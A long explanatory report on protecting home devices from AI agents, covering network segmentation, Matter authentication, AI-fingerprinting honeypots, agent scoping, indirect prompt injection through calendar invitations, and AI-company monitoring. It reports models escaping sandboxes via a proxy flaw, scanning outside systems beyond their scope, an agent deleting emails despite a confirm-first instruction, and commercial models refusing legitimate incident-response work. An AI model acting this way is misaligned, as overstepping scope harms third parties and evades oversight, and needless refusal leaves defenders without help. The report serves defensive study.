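A heating controller is safe from a stranger's agent if the agent can't reach it, or if the controller rejects commands from senders it hasn't authenticated. A defence can interrupt the agent when it tries to find the device, identify it, learn its interface or control it. Checking who sent each control command is the most reliable defence, because the other defences fail once something on the network acts for an outsider. But owners can rarely add a login to a product that came without one, so the network is often the only part they can change.

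### Making devices harder to find

The most useful change is to make devices unreachable from the internet. An owner can delete router settings that let in outside connections, and switch off the feature that lets devices create such settings themselves. The owner can still check a camera from work by first connecting to the home network through an encrypted tunnel that requires a key. *Performance Evaluation for Privacy-preserving Control of Domestic IoT Devices* (2022) proposes this arrangement. The same arrangement would have kept out the attacker who guessed passwords on more than 600 firewalls, because their management pages would not have been reachable from the internet.

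Stopping a device such as a speaker from announcing itself on the home network helps less, because a program can still find it by trying every address on the network. The owner's own apps may also no longer find it.

Neither measure stops an agent that is already on the Wi-Fi. Segmenting the network does more, because the router then blocks messages between its parts. A guest network is the simplest form. *Dissecting IoT Device Provisioning Process* (2023) gives each device, or each group of devices, its own Wi-Fi name and password. The devices couldn't distinguish these names from the home's real one, and they kept working as long as the router passed messages between them and the maker's cloud. Most mid-range home routers can divide a network, according to the 2022 design, but few people do it for connected devices. *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments*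 (2023) attributes this partly to the manual, expert work required.

### Twenty devices on one network or three

Suppose a home has 20 devices besides the router:

- Six personal devices: three phones, two laptops and a tablet.
- Six media devices: a television, a cheap TV box, three speakers and a printer.
- Eight appliances: two cameras, three smart plugs, a thermostat, a vacuum and a lighting hub.

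On a flat network, each of the 20 devices can reach the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. Giving each group its own segment reduces this to 15 + 15 + 28 = 58 pairs. The table shows how many devices an intruder could reach directly from three starting points as rules are added one at a time.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can connect | From the TV box | From a camera | From a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
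| One flat network | 190 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Three segments, nothing crosses | 58 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Personal devices may also connect to media devices | 94 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Appliances may no longer connect to each other | 66 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| One speaker may also control the three plugs | 69 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

The strict version in the second row breaks things the family will notice immediately. Phones can't play music on the speakers, send video to the television or print. The speaker that switched the plugs by voice over the local network can no longer do so. The camera and lighting apps probably still work through the makers' clouds, but only while the internet connection is up.

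The third row restores music, video and printing, but only if the router also relays announcements between segments, which it normally doesn't. Only the personal devices can start these connections, so an infected TV box still can't reach the laptops. The fourth row causes this family little inconvenience, but it would stop a camera from saving video to a recorder in the same segment. Companies need similar exceptions. *IoT Network Security* (2020) gives the example of a manager who wants to watch a security camera from an office laptop.

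The last row shows how an exception can undo some of the protection. An intruder on the TV box can't reach the plugs directly but might take over the speaker and use its access. Putting the TV box in its own segment would be safer.

A household with only a main and a guest network could move all 14 media devices and appliances to the guest network. That leaves 106 pairs of devices that can reach each other, or 15 if the guest network also blocks traffic between its devices, though the phones then lose local access to the speakers and the printer.

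Even with segmentation, the owner's agent on a laptop can reach every device the laptop can, which is 11 devices in the final arrangement. Segmentation also doesn't secure the cloud services that devices connect to. A DJI Romo in its own segment would still have sent its floor plan to the broker that shared it with Azdoufal.

### Asking before software searches the network

Phones, computers and browsers now prompt the owner for permission before some software can reach the local network. This control is narrower than segmentation because it can block one app without affecting the rest of the phone.

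Apple's *TN3179* explains that the system shows an alert the first time a program tries to contact a local device, and saves the user's answer. Apple introduced the alert on iPhones with iOS 14 and on Macs with macOS 15. But macOS automatically allows access for command-line tools that a user runs from Terminal and any programs those tools start. Coding agents often run this way, so one could scan a home network without triggering the alert.

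Android Developers' *Local network permission* describes a newer rule: Android 17 blocks local access by default, but only for apps that their developers have updated for that version. Older apps keep their access for now, and an app that already has a related permission, such as Bluetooth, gets local access without asking the user again. The rule could eventually stop a hidden proxy app on a guest's phone from reaching the family's TV box, which is how Kimwolf got into homes, but a criminal can keep using an old version of the app. Android also lets the user pick a single device from a system menu, so the app never needs access to the whole network.

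A malicious web page can make a visitor's browser send requests to the visitor's own router, for example to change its settings. *Local network access*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, describes how browsers now sort addresses into public, local and same-computer, and require the user's permission before a public site can contact the other two. According to OpenReplay's *Chrome's Local Network Access (LNA) Permission Explained*, Chrome has enforced this since version 142. The prompt is for permission to "look for and connect to any device on your local network", so an owner who agrees in order to use one printer also exposes other devices, such as speakers. The rule doesn't cover an agent that sends requests with its own tools instead of a browser.

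### Telling strangers less

A device is harder to identify if its login page omits the model name and its replies omit the software version. It can also give every unauthenticated request the same short refusal. The owner loses nothing, and an agent can no longer use error messages to correct its guesses.

This only slows an agent down. Mahmood and colleagues found that a language model can still identify many devices when one clue is missing. Encrypted traffic can also reveal what a device is and what it is doing. In *Beyond the Hype*, Losty, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied encrypted traffic from products that use the Matter standard. From the size and timing of messages, they could tell bulbs from plugs about 94% of the time and name the vendor in 52.6% of cases. They could also reliably tell when someone switched a light on or off.

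### Checking who sent the command

Each of the main defences at the last step would have changed the outcome of a known case, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Defence | Case it would have changed | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A different password on each device | Mirai's list of factory logins | A flaw in the login itself |
| A button press to pair a new app | Knight's stereo, which obeyed anyone on the Wi-Fi | Software on a phone that is already paired |
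| Signed requests that work only once | The copied commands that smart plugs accepted | Theft of the signing key |
| Broker rules for each user | The DJI Romo vacuums | Theft of the owner's account |
| Debug access off by default | Kimwolf's TV boxes | A backdoor the maker built in, as with XCPE |

A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from resending a copied request, because the copy carries a valid signature. The sender also has to include a value that changes each time, such as a counter, and sign it with the rest of the request. The device then rejects any request that repeats an earlier value. This would have stopped the copying attack of Ganiuly and colleagues.

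A manufacturer can add broker rules for every customer at once, as DJI did, but a fix inside the device reaches only the devices that receive the update.

A physical button is a good defence against an agent because software can't press it, but it only works if the person pressing it knows what they are approving. If their own agent asks them to press the button to "finish setup", most owners will probably do it.

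### How Matter checks devices and controllers

Matter, the shared smart-home standard that appeared in 2022, combines several of these defences. Losty and Mandalari (2026), in *An Analysis of Matter IoT Security Against International Standards and Regulatory Framework*, count 3,856 certified models. A controller, usually a hub or smart speaker, adds a device in these steps:

1. The owner scans a code on the device, which contains a passcode. The controller and the device use the passcode to set up an encrypted connection without sending the passcode itself.
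2. The device presents a certificate from its maker and proves that it holds the matching private key. The controller checks the certificate against a public ledger of certified products.
3. The device creates a new pair of keys for this home, and the controller signs a certificate for them. Silicon Labs, a chip maker, notes that the device receives the Wi-Fi password only after the controller has verified it.
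4. From then on, the controller and the device show each other their home certificates at the start of a session and agree on fresh encryption keys.

Each device also keeps a list of who may do what. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) describes the list's four levels of permission: viewing data, operating the device, managing its settings, and full administration. Authentication and authorisation are therefore separate, and the device itself enforces both.

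In the second step, the device has to prove that it is a certified product, but the controller doesn't, so any software with the passcode can act as a controller. An owner can therefore pair an AI agent with a Matter bulb and give it permission only to operate the bulb. A stranger's agent on the same Wi-Fi can format a command correctly, because the standard is public, but it lacks the certificate needed to send it.

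Matter thus makes devices easy to identify and learn about, and relies on the last step for protection. One TP-Link plug that Losty and colleagues tested kept announcing its vendor, product number, type and name after its owner had set it up. Matter devices are meant to change an identifier to prevent long-term tracking, but a Cync plug kept the same one for 263 days. The protection at the last step worked in their tests of 25 Matter devices, in which they saw no unencrypted commands.

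### What Matter leaves open

Many Matter products also have an older interface for the maker's own app, and Matter's checks don't apply to it. For *Seamlessly Insecure* (2024), Shafqat and Ranganathan bought 15 Matter devices and paired each with a hub. A day later, a researcher playing an outsider tried to pair with the devices from about 30 feet outside the home. The outsider had no Wi-Fi password, no pairing code and no previous contact with the devices.

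The outsider was able to connect to five of the 15 devices. All five worked with an app called AiDot, and their Bluetooth pairing with the app was still open because the owner had never used it. The outsider could control the bulbs and plugs, read their activity records and learn the name of the home's Wi-Fi network. The owner's hub kept working and gave no warning. The same attack failed on AiDot's Wi-Fi bulbs without Matter because their owners had to set them up with the app, which closed the pairing.

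Network segmentation wouldn't have helped because the attack came over Bluetooth. Shafqat and Ranganathan want makers to allow only one way of managing a device at a time. They reported the problem to the makers. Losty and colleagues later recorded software updates for bulbs from two of the affected brands, but none for a plug from a third. They don't say whether the updates fixed the problem.

Updates are a general weakness. Only 16% of the devices in that study received an update between June 2024 and November 2025, and half still ran the 2022 version of Matter. Losty and Mandalari compared Matter with 18 security frameworks and note that it sets no minimum period for updates and lets manufacturers decide how to store keys.

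How a device stores its keys matters to anyone who shares a home. Nino and colleagues showed that a person with a few hours alone with a device could extract its keys and copy them to a small hidden device. The hidden device then joined the home's Matter network and could watch and control the other products after the person had left. The researchers consider guests, landlords and controlling partners as possible attackers. An agent on a laptop can't extract the keys or hide the device, but it could afterwards operate the network through the hidden device.

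### Noticing an agent at work

A router can easily flag a fast scan, which contacts hundreds of addresses in seconds, because a phone app normally contacts only a few local devices. But an agent could try one address every ten minutes and still cover a home network's 254 addresses in about 42 hours. Dividing the network into segments helps because the router can detect every attempt to cross between them, though it may not record traffic within a segment. If the rules forbid a camera from contacting anything else in the home, even one attempt is suspicious.

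A debug session on a TV box is an even clearer sign, because few families have a reason to open one. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) also lists large model transfers and long-running computation among the signs of an AI worm. Whether a large transfer is suspicious depends on the type of device. A 4 GB model is roughly as large as an evening of video, so downloading one would hardly stand out on a TV box but would be extraordinary on a thermostat.

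The time that computation takes gives defenders longer to respond. According to Red Code, Anthropic estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to prepare devices to run a model, and that the larger Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150. If the number of infected devices doubled in that time, defenders would have to clean each device within an average of 40 hours at the fastest rate, or nine days at the slowest, to stop the growth. Few owners can see how busy a TV box's processor is, but a smart plug that measures power might show that the box is working through the night.

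False alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion detection. If a detector wrongly flags each device on one day in a thousand, a household with twenty devices gets about seven false alarms a year. If it also catches the year's only real intrusion, only about 12% of its alarms are real. The owner's own agent adds more false alarms, because its scans look just like those of a stranger's agent.

### Decoys that try to recognise AI agents

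A honeypot avoids much of this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. It is harder to tell whether the intruder is an AI agent, a script or a person.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, their decoy that imitates AI services, for eight weeks from May to July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one. Many addresses belonged to known scanning companies. The decoy included planted passwords for intruders to steal and hidden markers that would reappear if a language model processed its output. Nobody used the passwords, no marker reappeared, and no visitor carried out the kind of multi-step session expected of an agent.

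That doesn't show that agents are rare, because the researchers ran one server for a short time and had not planted the passwords anywhere that thieves would look. InferD also gives fixed answers and runs no model, so a capable agent could ask it a question that requires reasoning, notice the poor reply and leave. The decoy received 601 requests carrying a program that steals cloud passwords, all from three addresses. A second search of the stored requests found three more suspicious items, which were harmless images.

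*Honeyval* (2026) tests the opposite design, in which a language model writes the replies of the decoy, or honeypot. These honeypots fooled most attacking agents, and they kept most agents busy for longer than a rule-based honeypot did. In most pairings of honeypot and attacker, the honeypot also cost less to run than the attack.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the AI model behind an attack. One of their decoys appears to hold passwords for electrical substations. To open a session, the visitor must state which AI model it uses, as if the protocol required it. The decoy rejects common false answers, such as the names of retired models. The visitor must then write short work notes, whose style can be matched against samples from known models.

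Across 15 models, the stated model name was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Writing style alone identified the model in 45% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using the name when there was a valid one and the style otherwise identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs. A separate decoy identified the harness in 92% of runs, mainly from how the harness hid passwords, cut off slow commands and ran several commands at once.

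An attacker can tell the agent to lie about its name. When the researchers did this with six models, the stated name was right in 8% of runs, down from 95%. The style test's score fell only from 81% to 77%. Those scores come from a single type of attack, so they aren't comparable with the 45% to 54% above.

The request worked because it looked like part of the agent's task. The team compared it with a hidden instruction telling the agent to identify itself, a common trick in earlier honeypots. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs when asked through the protocol field, but in none of the 30 runs with the hidden instruction, which they recognised as a trick.

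Pasquini and colleagues sent only AI agents into their decoys, so their results don't show how often the method would mistake a person or a script for an agent. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of InferD's 2,342 visitors, it would report about 23 agents even if there were none. Agents can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite Rouxii, an attack agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described the signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

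The approach would be hard to transfer to household devices. A decoy speaker can't plausibly demand a written explanation the way a decoy guarding valuable keys can. An agent changing the volume sends one or two short requests, which reveal almost nothing about its writing style. A fake camera at home is still useful as an alarm if it ignores ordinary searches by phone apps and reports only attempts to log in or send commands.

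### Letting an agent check its owner's network

An owner can also use an agent to look for open devices before a stranger does. Agents can be good at this: Knight's agent found an open stereo and an exposed printer without being told the brands. But there is little evidence on how much they miss. To measure that, testers need a complete list of the weaknesses, which nobody has for an ordinary home. In Ho's simulated water plant, where there was such a list, three of the four models missed most of the weaknesses.

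An audit covers only what the agent's computer can reach. An audit run from a laptop on the Wi-Fi would miss an AiDot bulb with open Bluetooth pairing, a cloud broker like DJI's, and anything in a network segment the laptop can't reach. An owner with three segments should run the audit from each of them and compare the results with the router's list of connected devices and the devices actually in the house.

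The agent's findings need checking. A claim that anyone can control a speaker is believable if the agent changes the music, but a warning about old software may be wrong because the agent misidentified the model. Reading a device's status is usually enough to show that it's open, so the agent doesn't need to change settings or guess passwords. After the owner fixes a problem, the agent should repeat the request that worked before and confirm that it now fails.

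### Devices that cannot be fixed

Some devices will never get an update, and others use protocols that don't support logins. The choices are to isolate the device, replace it or filter its traffic. *IoT Sentinel* (2016) describes a home gateway that does much of this automatically. It identifies each new device, moves vulnerable ones to an untrusted part of the network and blocks the connections they don't need. If a device has its own mobile connection, the gateway can't control that connection, so the system tells the owner to remove the device.

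The strictest isolation also cuts the device off from the internet. *Closing the Blinds* (2017) found that every device tested lost some or all of its functions when a firewall kept its traffic inside the home. The Matter smart home standard has improved this considerably. Most of the devices that Losty and colleagues tested offline still worked fully after 18 hours, though they would miss any updates that came over the internet. An old Modbus controller can go behind a computer that checks each user's login and is the only machine allowed to contact it.

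Isolation doesn't help with a TV box that came with a backdoor, because the box needs the internet to play films and the same connection lets criminals rent out the household's internet address. The only sure remedy is to unplug it and buy another kind. Owners may hesitate because the box seems to contain nothing worth stealing. In *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Nicolas Papernot, whose Toronto team built the adaptive worm, said makers secured such devices poorly because people saw them as "low-value targets". He said AI makes them useful for reaching other machines and as a source of computing power.

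Internet providers can act when a device's owner doesn't. A provider can see that a home is sending attack traffic or contacting a botnet's control server, and it can block the server, warn the customer or restrict the connection. It can also block lookups of public domain names that point to private addresses. That might have stopped some of Kimwolf's requests, depending on where the proxy software did the lookup. But the provider normally sees one address for the whole home, so it can't tell the customer which device to unplug. Blocking control servers would do little against a worm that runs its model on the infected devices and has no central server.

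## Limiting what an agent may reach

Dividing a network doesn't restrict the owner's own agent, so the person who runs the agent has to limit it separately. They can instruct the model, but it may misinterpret or fail to follow the instruction. A setting in the harness, the operating system or the router applies regardless of the model's output.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
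| A separate computer, virtual machine or container | Use of the owner's files and stored login keys | The owner has to copy in whatever the agent needs |
| A list of permitted addresses | Contact with any other device or website | The agent can't find new devices or look up a manual until the owner extends the list |
| A credential for one device | Control of other devices that check credentials | More setup, and many products have a single login for everything |
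| Read-only access at first | Wrong settings and unexpected movement | The agent can't test whether a command works |
| Approval before physical or irreversible actions | Unlocked doors, erased recordings, failed firmware updates | Nothing happens while the owner is asleep |
| A log that the agent can't change | Nothing directly, but the owner can see what went wrong | Someone has to read it, and it contains private data |

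Running the agent on a separate machine would have made a difference in Will Knight's house, where it used a login key from his own computer to get into a Linux computer. OpenClaw, a popular program for running an agent around the clock, can run its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. Its developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". By default, the sandbox has no outside network connection, so the agent can't use those tools to install software or play music on a speaker. The University of Cambridge is less strict with coding agents. It runs them in small virtual machines that block every website by default, and staff allow the sites that a project needs.

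Any address an agent is allowed to reach can give it a way around the limits on its access. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes a test environment in which OpenAI's models could go online only to install software packages through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

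For unauthenticated devices, the list of addresses an agent is allowed to reach matters more than the credentials it holds. An agent that has only the password for one speaker can still control a camera that requires no password.

Some equipment makes it easier to separate reading from writing. In 2026 Anthropic began previewing the Model Hardware Standard, which gives laboratory and factory devices distinct read and write commands and a reference file that lists their safety limits. The same file also helps an agent operate a device it has never seen before, removing much of the work of learning an interface. Read-only access isn't always harmless, since reading is the main danger with a device such as a bedroom camera.

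Approval works only if the harness holds the command back until a person agrees. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). Too many requests also weaken approval, because people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. Someone who has just approved forty volume changes may approve unlocking the front door without reading the request, so it is better to let the agent change the volume freely and have it ask only before unlocking the door.

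### "Find my speakers and play music"

Suppose an agent receives this request on a laptop in a block of flats with shared Wi-Fi. The owner could add a written scope that covers three things:

- **Network:** the building's Wi-Fi only, and not the employer's network that the laptop also connects to.
- **Devices:** two speakers, which the owner identifies by name and hardware address.
- **Actions:** read the status, play, pause, and set the volume to at most 40%.

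The scope also requires the agent to send nothing more to any other device it finds, and to stop if the speakers don't respond.

| What the agent finds | What it might do with the request alone | What it may do under the scope |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's speakers | Play music at any volume | Play music at up to 40% |
| A neighbour's speaker of the same brand | Play music there too | Leave it alone |
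| A neighbour's printer | Query it further, or print a test page | Record that it isn't a speaker |
| An open camera | View the picture to see whose it is | Report the address and any make it has already seen |
| No reply from the owner's speakers | Search more widely, or use another speaker | Stop and ask |

The camera is the hardest case. If it belongs to the owner, the owner would want to know that anyone can watch it. But if it belongs to a neighbour, looking at the picture to find out whose it is would be spying. The owner can usually tell from the address and make whether the camera is theirs, without anybody viewing the picture.

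A firewall could enforce most of this scope, but the agent can't search for speakers if it may contact only those it already knows. One solution is to have an ordinary discovery program list the devices and the owner pick the two speakers before the agent gets access to their addresses. This takes the owner a minute and removes some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. A firewall that filters only by address also can't allow a volume of 40% while blocking 90%, so the harness has to check the volume.

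The evidence that a written scope helps comes mainly from Anthropic's failed tests. One of its models couldn't reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. Soon after the events, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggested that the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. In later replays, a reminder lost much of its effect within a few steps, which is a reason to enforce the scope in software as well.

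Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the surroundings ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents, the claim was false and encouraged the models to treat real systems as simulated. Telling an agent that every device on the network belongs to its owner could similarly lead it to treat a neighbour's speaker as the owner's. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved, since agents often look elsewhere when it can't. An owner can do the same by checking that their speaker is plugged in before asking an agent to use it.

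### When a stranger gets into the agent

An agent that runs a home needs the logins for its devices, and often for the owner's email and messages as well. A stranger who gets into the agent can use all of these logins without scanning the home or learning how any device works.

Owners of OpenClaw agents control them through a page in a web browser. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticised Palisade's test environments, found that when this page was misconfigured and exposed to the internet, outsiders could read the agent's complete settings, including every stored credential. They could also read months of private messages, impersonate the owner and change what the owner saw. O'Reilly said a quick search found hundreds of such servers, according to Krebs on Security.

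Other reported counts are much larger. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 control pages on the internet on 31 January 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* notes that most of the pages in the Censys count still required an access token. By default, the page could be opened only from the computer it ran on, so most of these owners had probably changed a setting or used a server that forwarded outside connections.

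Forwarding was risky because a request that came through a program on the same computer could look local and receive automatic trust. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the current rules:

- The control page requires authentication by default, even from the same computer.
- The program refuses to start if other machines can reach it and the owner hasn't set up authentication.
- It no longer treats a forwarded connection as local.

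These rules fix the worst mistake, but OpenClaw has had other leaks. Before version 2026.4.22, outsiders could read some of the control page's settings without a token even when authentication was on, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth*. An earlier flaw in the Mac app put the token and password into the browser's address bar and storage.

A stolen token still gives full control of the agent, because the shared token can't be limited to one task. OpenClaw's developers also say that it isn't designed to separate users who don't trust each other. Everyone in a household who shares an agent can use all of its abilities, so a lodger who is only allowed to choose the music needs a separate agent with its own credentials.

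### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

A stranger can give an agent instructions without reaching its control page if the agent reads something the stranger has written. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as instructions in outside content that influence an agent even though their source has no authority over it. The attack is possible because the model receives the owner's request and the outside content together as text and has to determine which parts to treat as instructions.

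*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that instructions hidden in calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home. The researchers sent the invitations to their own accounts, then asked Gemini about their meetings. Gemini read the invitations and, later in the conversation, switched lights, turned on a boiler and opened windows. An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address. A login on the boiler wouldn't have helped, because the assistant already had the owner's permission to use it.

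Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers propose further measures, such as a countdown with a cancel button and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside content. They also propose preventing the part that reads the calendar from starting the part that runs the home, though the owner would then lose some useful automation, such as heating the house in time for the end of the last meeting. They estimate that a combination of measures would make such attacks unlikely, but they based this on risk scores and didn't test it.

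An agent looking up an unfamiliar device reads many web pages, which can also contain hidden instructions that it may follow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which hidden instructions succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models, and 50% to 80% of the time against coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Those tests used older models and other kinds of tasks, so they don't show how often a web page could make a current agent turn on a heater.

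A more cautious model is only a partial answer, because it may also fail to act when its owner needs it to. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out 17 scenes in a home and asked whether an assistant should carry out a particular action. It should not in 14 of them, for example because the words came from the television, but it should in the other three, including one with a real fall.

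| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Right actions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Model that sees video | 0 | 0 |
| The same model with a transcript of the sound | 4 | 0 |
| Several models, with another to settle disagreements | 1 | 1 |

Every arrangement of AI models missed the fall. A system that never acted would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82%), as often as the best system tested. The other three scenes are far too few for a reliable success rate, and the researchers worked out the detectors' responses by hand instead of running the detectors. They used fairly small models, so a leading model might do better. Still, the pilot shows why a test of a home assistant should count missed commands as well as unsafe actions.

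### Safeguards at the AI companies

Companies that run models for customers can add limits that the customers don't control. Models often refuse to help with attacks, but not consistently, and the model used in VEXA-IoT seldom refused. Anthropic's public models also have classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware.

Anthropic tested several of these safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. The classifiers on the public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Those in Claude Code's automatic mode, which lets the agent work without asking for each approval, would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. These results may overstate how well the safeguards work, since Anthropic tested its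 own products on cases it already knew about.

Anthropic gives outside testers and selected partners models with reduced cyber restrictions, so that they can measure what a model can do or carry out defensive work. This vetted access removes the safeguards that would have blocked the three incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models in this way to follow new rules. Under these rules, tests run without internet access by default, and someone checks this before each test. The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, and a monitor ends any run that leaves its scope. Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 for other work.

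OpenAI made comparable changes after its models broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer permanent access rights and a network designed so that one break-in doesn't open a path to the internet. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which suggests how much similar protection might need elsewhere.

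OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Booz Allen's laboratory test showed that an agent can do a lot in an hour. Anthropic's live classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, which is safer but makes a false alarm more disruptive.

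OpenAI also replayed cases in which a model had misbehaved inside the company. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model found a resource missing and began exploring other machines, and it tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. That may be minor inside one company, but an agent that did the same in a block of flats would be trying to enter the neighbours' devices.

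### The cost to defenders

Hugging Face's security staff ran into these safeguards while investigating the break-in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's report, explains that they wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because they ran it on their own computers, they also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

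Willison had a smaller version of the same problem when Claude Fable 5 wouldn't proofread his article about the incident. An owner who asks a commercial model to check whether a camera is open could also be refused, because an intruder would ask in the same words. Vetted access helps a security company that applied in advance, but it is little use to a household, or to a small firm that discovers a break-in before it has applied. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

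### Models that nobody supervises

None of these measures restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't check them or close an account. The user can leave out any separate classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Willison concludes that restrictions on commercial models may be making people less safe, because they hold back defenders while attackers can use something else. The Hugging Face case supports him, but it is only one case, and nobody can count the attacks that refusals prevented. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

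There is a good case for keeping the restrictions. The attackers who got into the FortiGate firewalls and the Monterrey water utility used commercial AI services, even though open-weight models were available. Stricter safeguards might have slowed them down or forced them to use a weaker model. This argument holds only while commercial models are clearly better at such work than open-weight ones.

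Some people would go further and ban developers from releasing the parameters of models that can carry out attacks. A ban would make the most capable models harder for criminals to get, but it would work only if developers in every leading country complied. It would also have left Hugging Face without the model it relied on.

The choice between these policies matters less for unauthenticated devices. Safeguards on commercial models may slow a break-in at a well-defended company, but they do very little to protect a device like Knight's stereo, which an agent can use without attacking anything.

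## What the law requires of device makers

Most product rules don't require manufacturers to make a device check who is sending it commands, though that would be the obvious legal remedy for a device like Will Knight's open stereo. These rules regulate passwords in products that have them, and often let makers argue that a product doesn't need a password.

The table applies four sets of rules to three products: a speaker that accepts commands from anyone on the local network, a TV box sold with its debug interface open, and a cloud service that, as with the DJI Romo, verifies a customer's identity but not which devices belong to them. The entries are interpretations, and a court could disagree with some of them.

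| Rules | Speaker | TV box | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since April 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but the maker must publish a contact for reports |
| EU radio rules, since August 2025 | Unclear | Breach, if the box has Wi-Fi | Mostly outside the rules |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Depends on the maker's risk assessment | Breach | Breach |
| US Cyber Trust Mark, voluntary | Requirements not settled | Requirements not settled | Included, but requirements not settled |

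### The standard behind the European rules

The British and EU rules both draw on ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices published in 2020. British makers can follow some of its provisions to show that they comply with the law. The first part of the EU's standard for radio equipment, CEN-CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), has an annex that matches its requirements to ETSI's. The American label builds on NIST criteria instead.

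ETSI's best-known provision bans shared default passwords. It begins "Where passwords are used", so a device with no password complies. Another provision requires authentication before anyone can change security settings over a network, but ETSI only recommends it for ordinary functions, such as playing music. Makers must also disable unused interfaces, which would cover the TV box's debug access.

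### The United Kingdom's three duties

The UK made only a few of these provisions compulsory. Its rules, in the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers of consumer devices have three duties:

- **Passwords:** each must be unique to the product or chosen by the user.
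- **Flaws:** the maker must publish a contact for reports and say when the person reporting will get a reply and progress updates.
- **Updates:** the maker must publish the date until which it will provide security updates.

The password rule bars makers from numbering their passwords "password1", "password2" and so on, or deriving them from serial numbers without accepted encryption. Mirai's list of factory logins wouldn't work against passwords that follow the rule. But the rule doesn't require a product to have a password, so the speaker and the TV box can both be sold without one.

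The password rule doesn't cover the cloud service either, because it applies only to the product and the software installed on it. It also excludes cryptographic keys and the keys that programs use to identify themselves. The duties on flaws and updates are wider and appear to include the maker's servers. A British customer who discovered a flaw like the Romo's would therefore have somewhere to report it. The flaw itself would not breach these rules, but it might breach data protection law, because a floor plan of someone's home can be personal data.

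### The EU radio rules and the home speaker

The EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment have applied since 1 August 2025 to products that connect to the internet, among others. They don't cover a TV box with only a cable connection. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*, makers may assess their own products if they apply the relevant EN 18031 standards and none of the Commission's restrictions affects the product. Otherwise they need an independent assessment, which 24 organisations were qualified to carry out when the Commission wrote the guidance.

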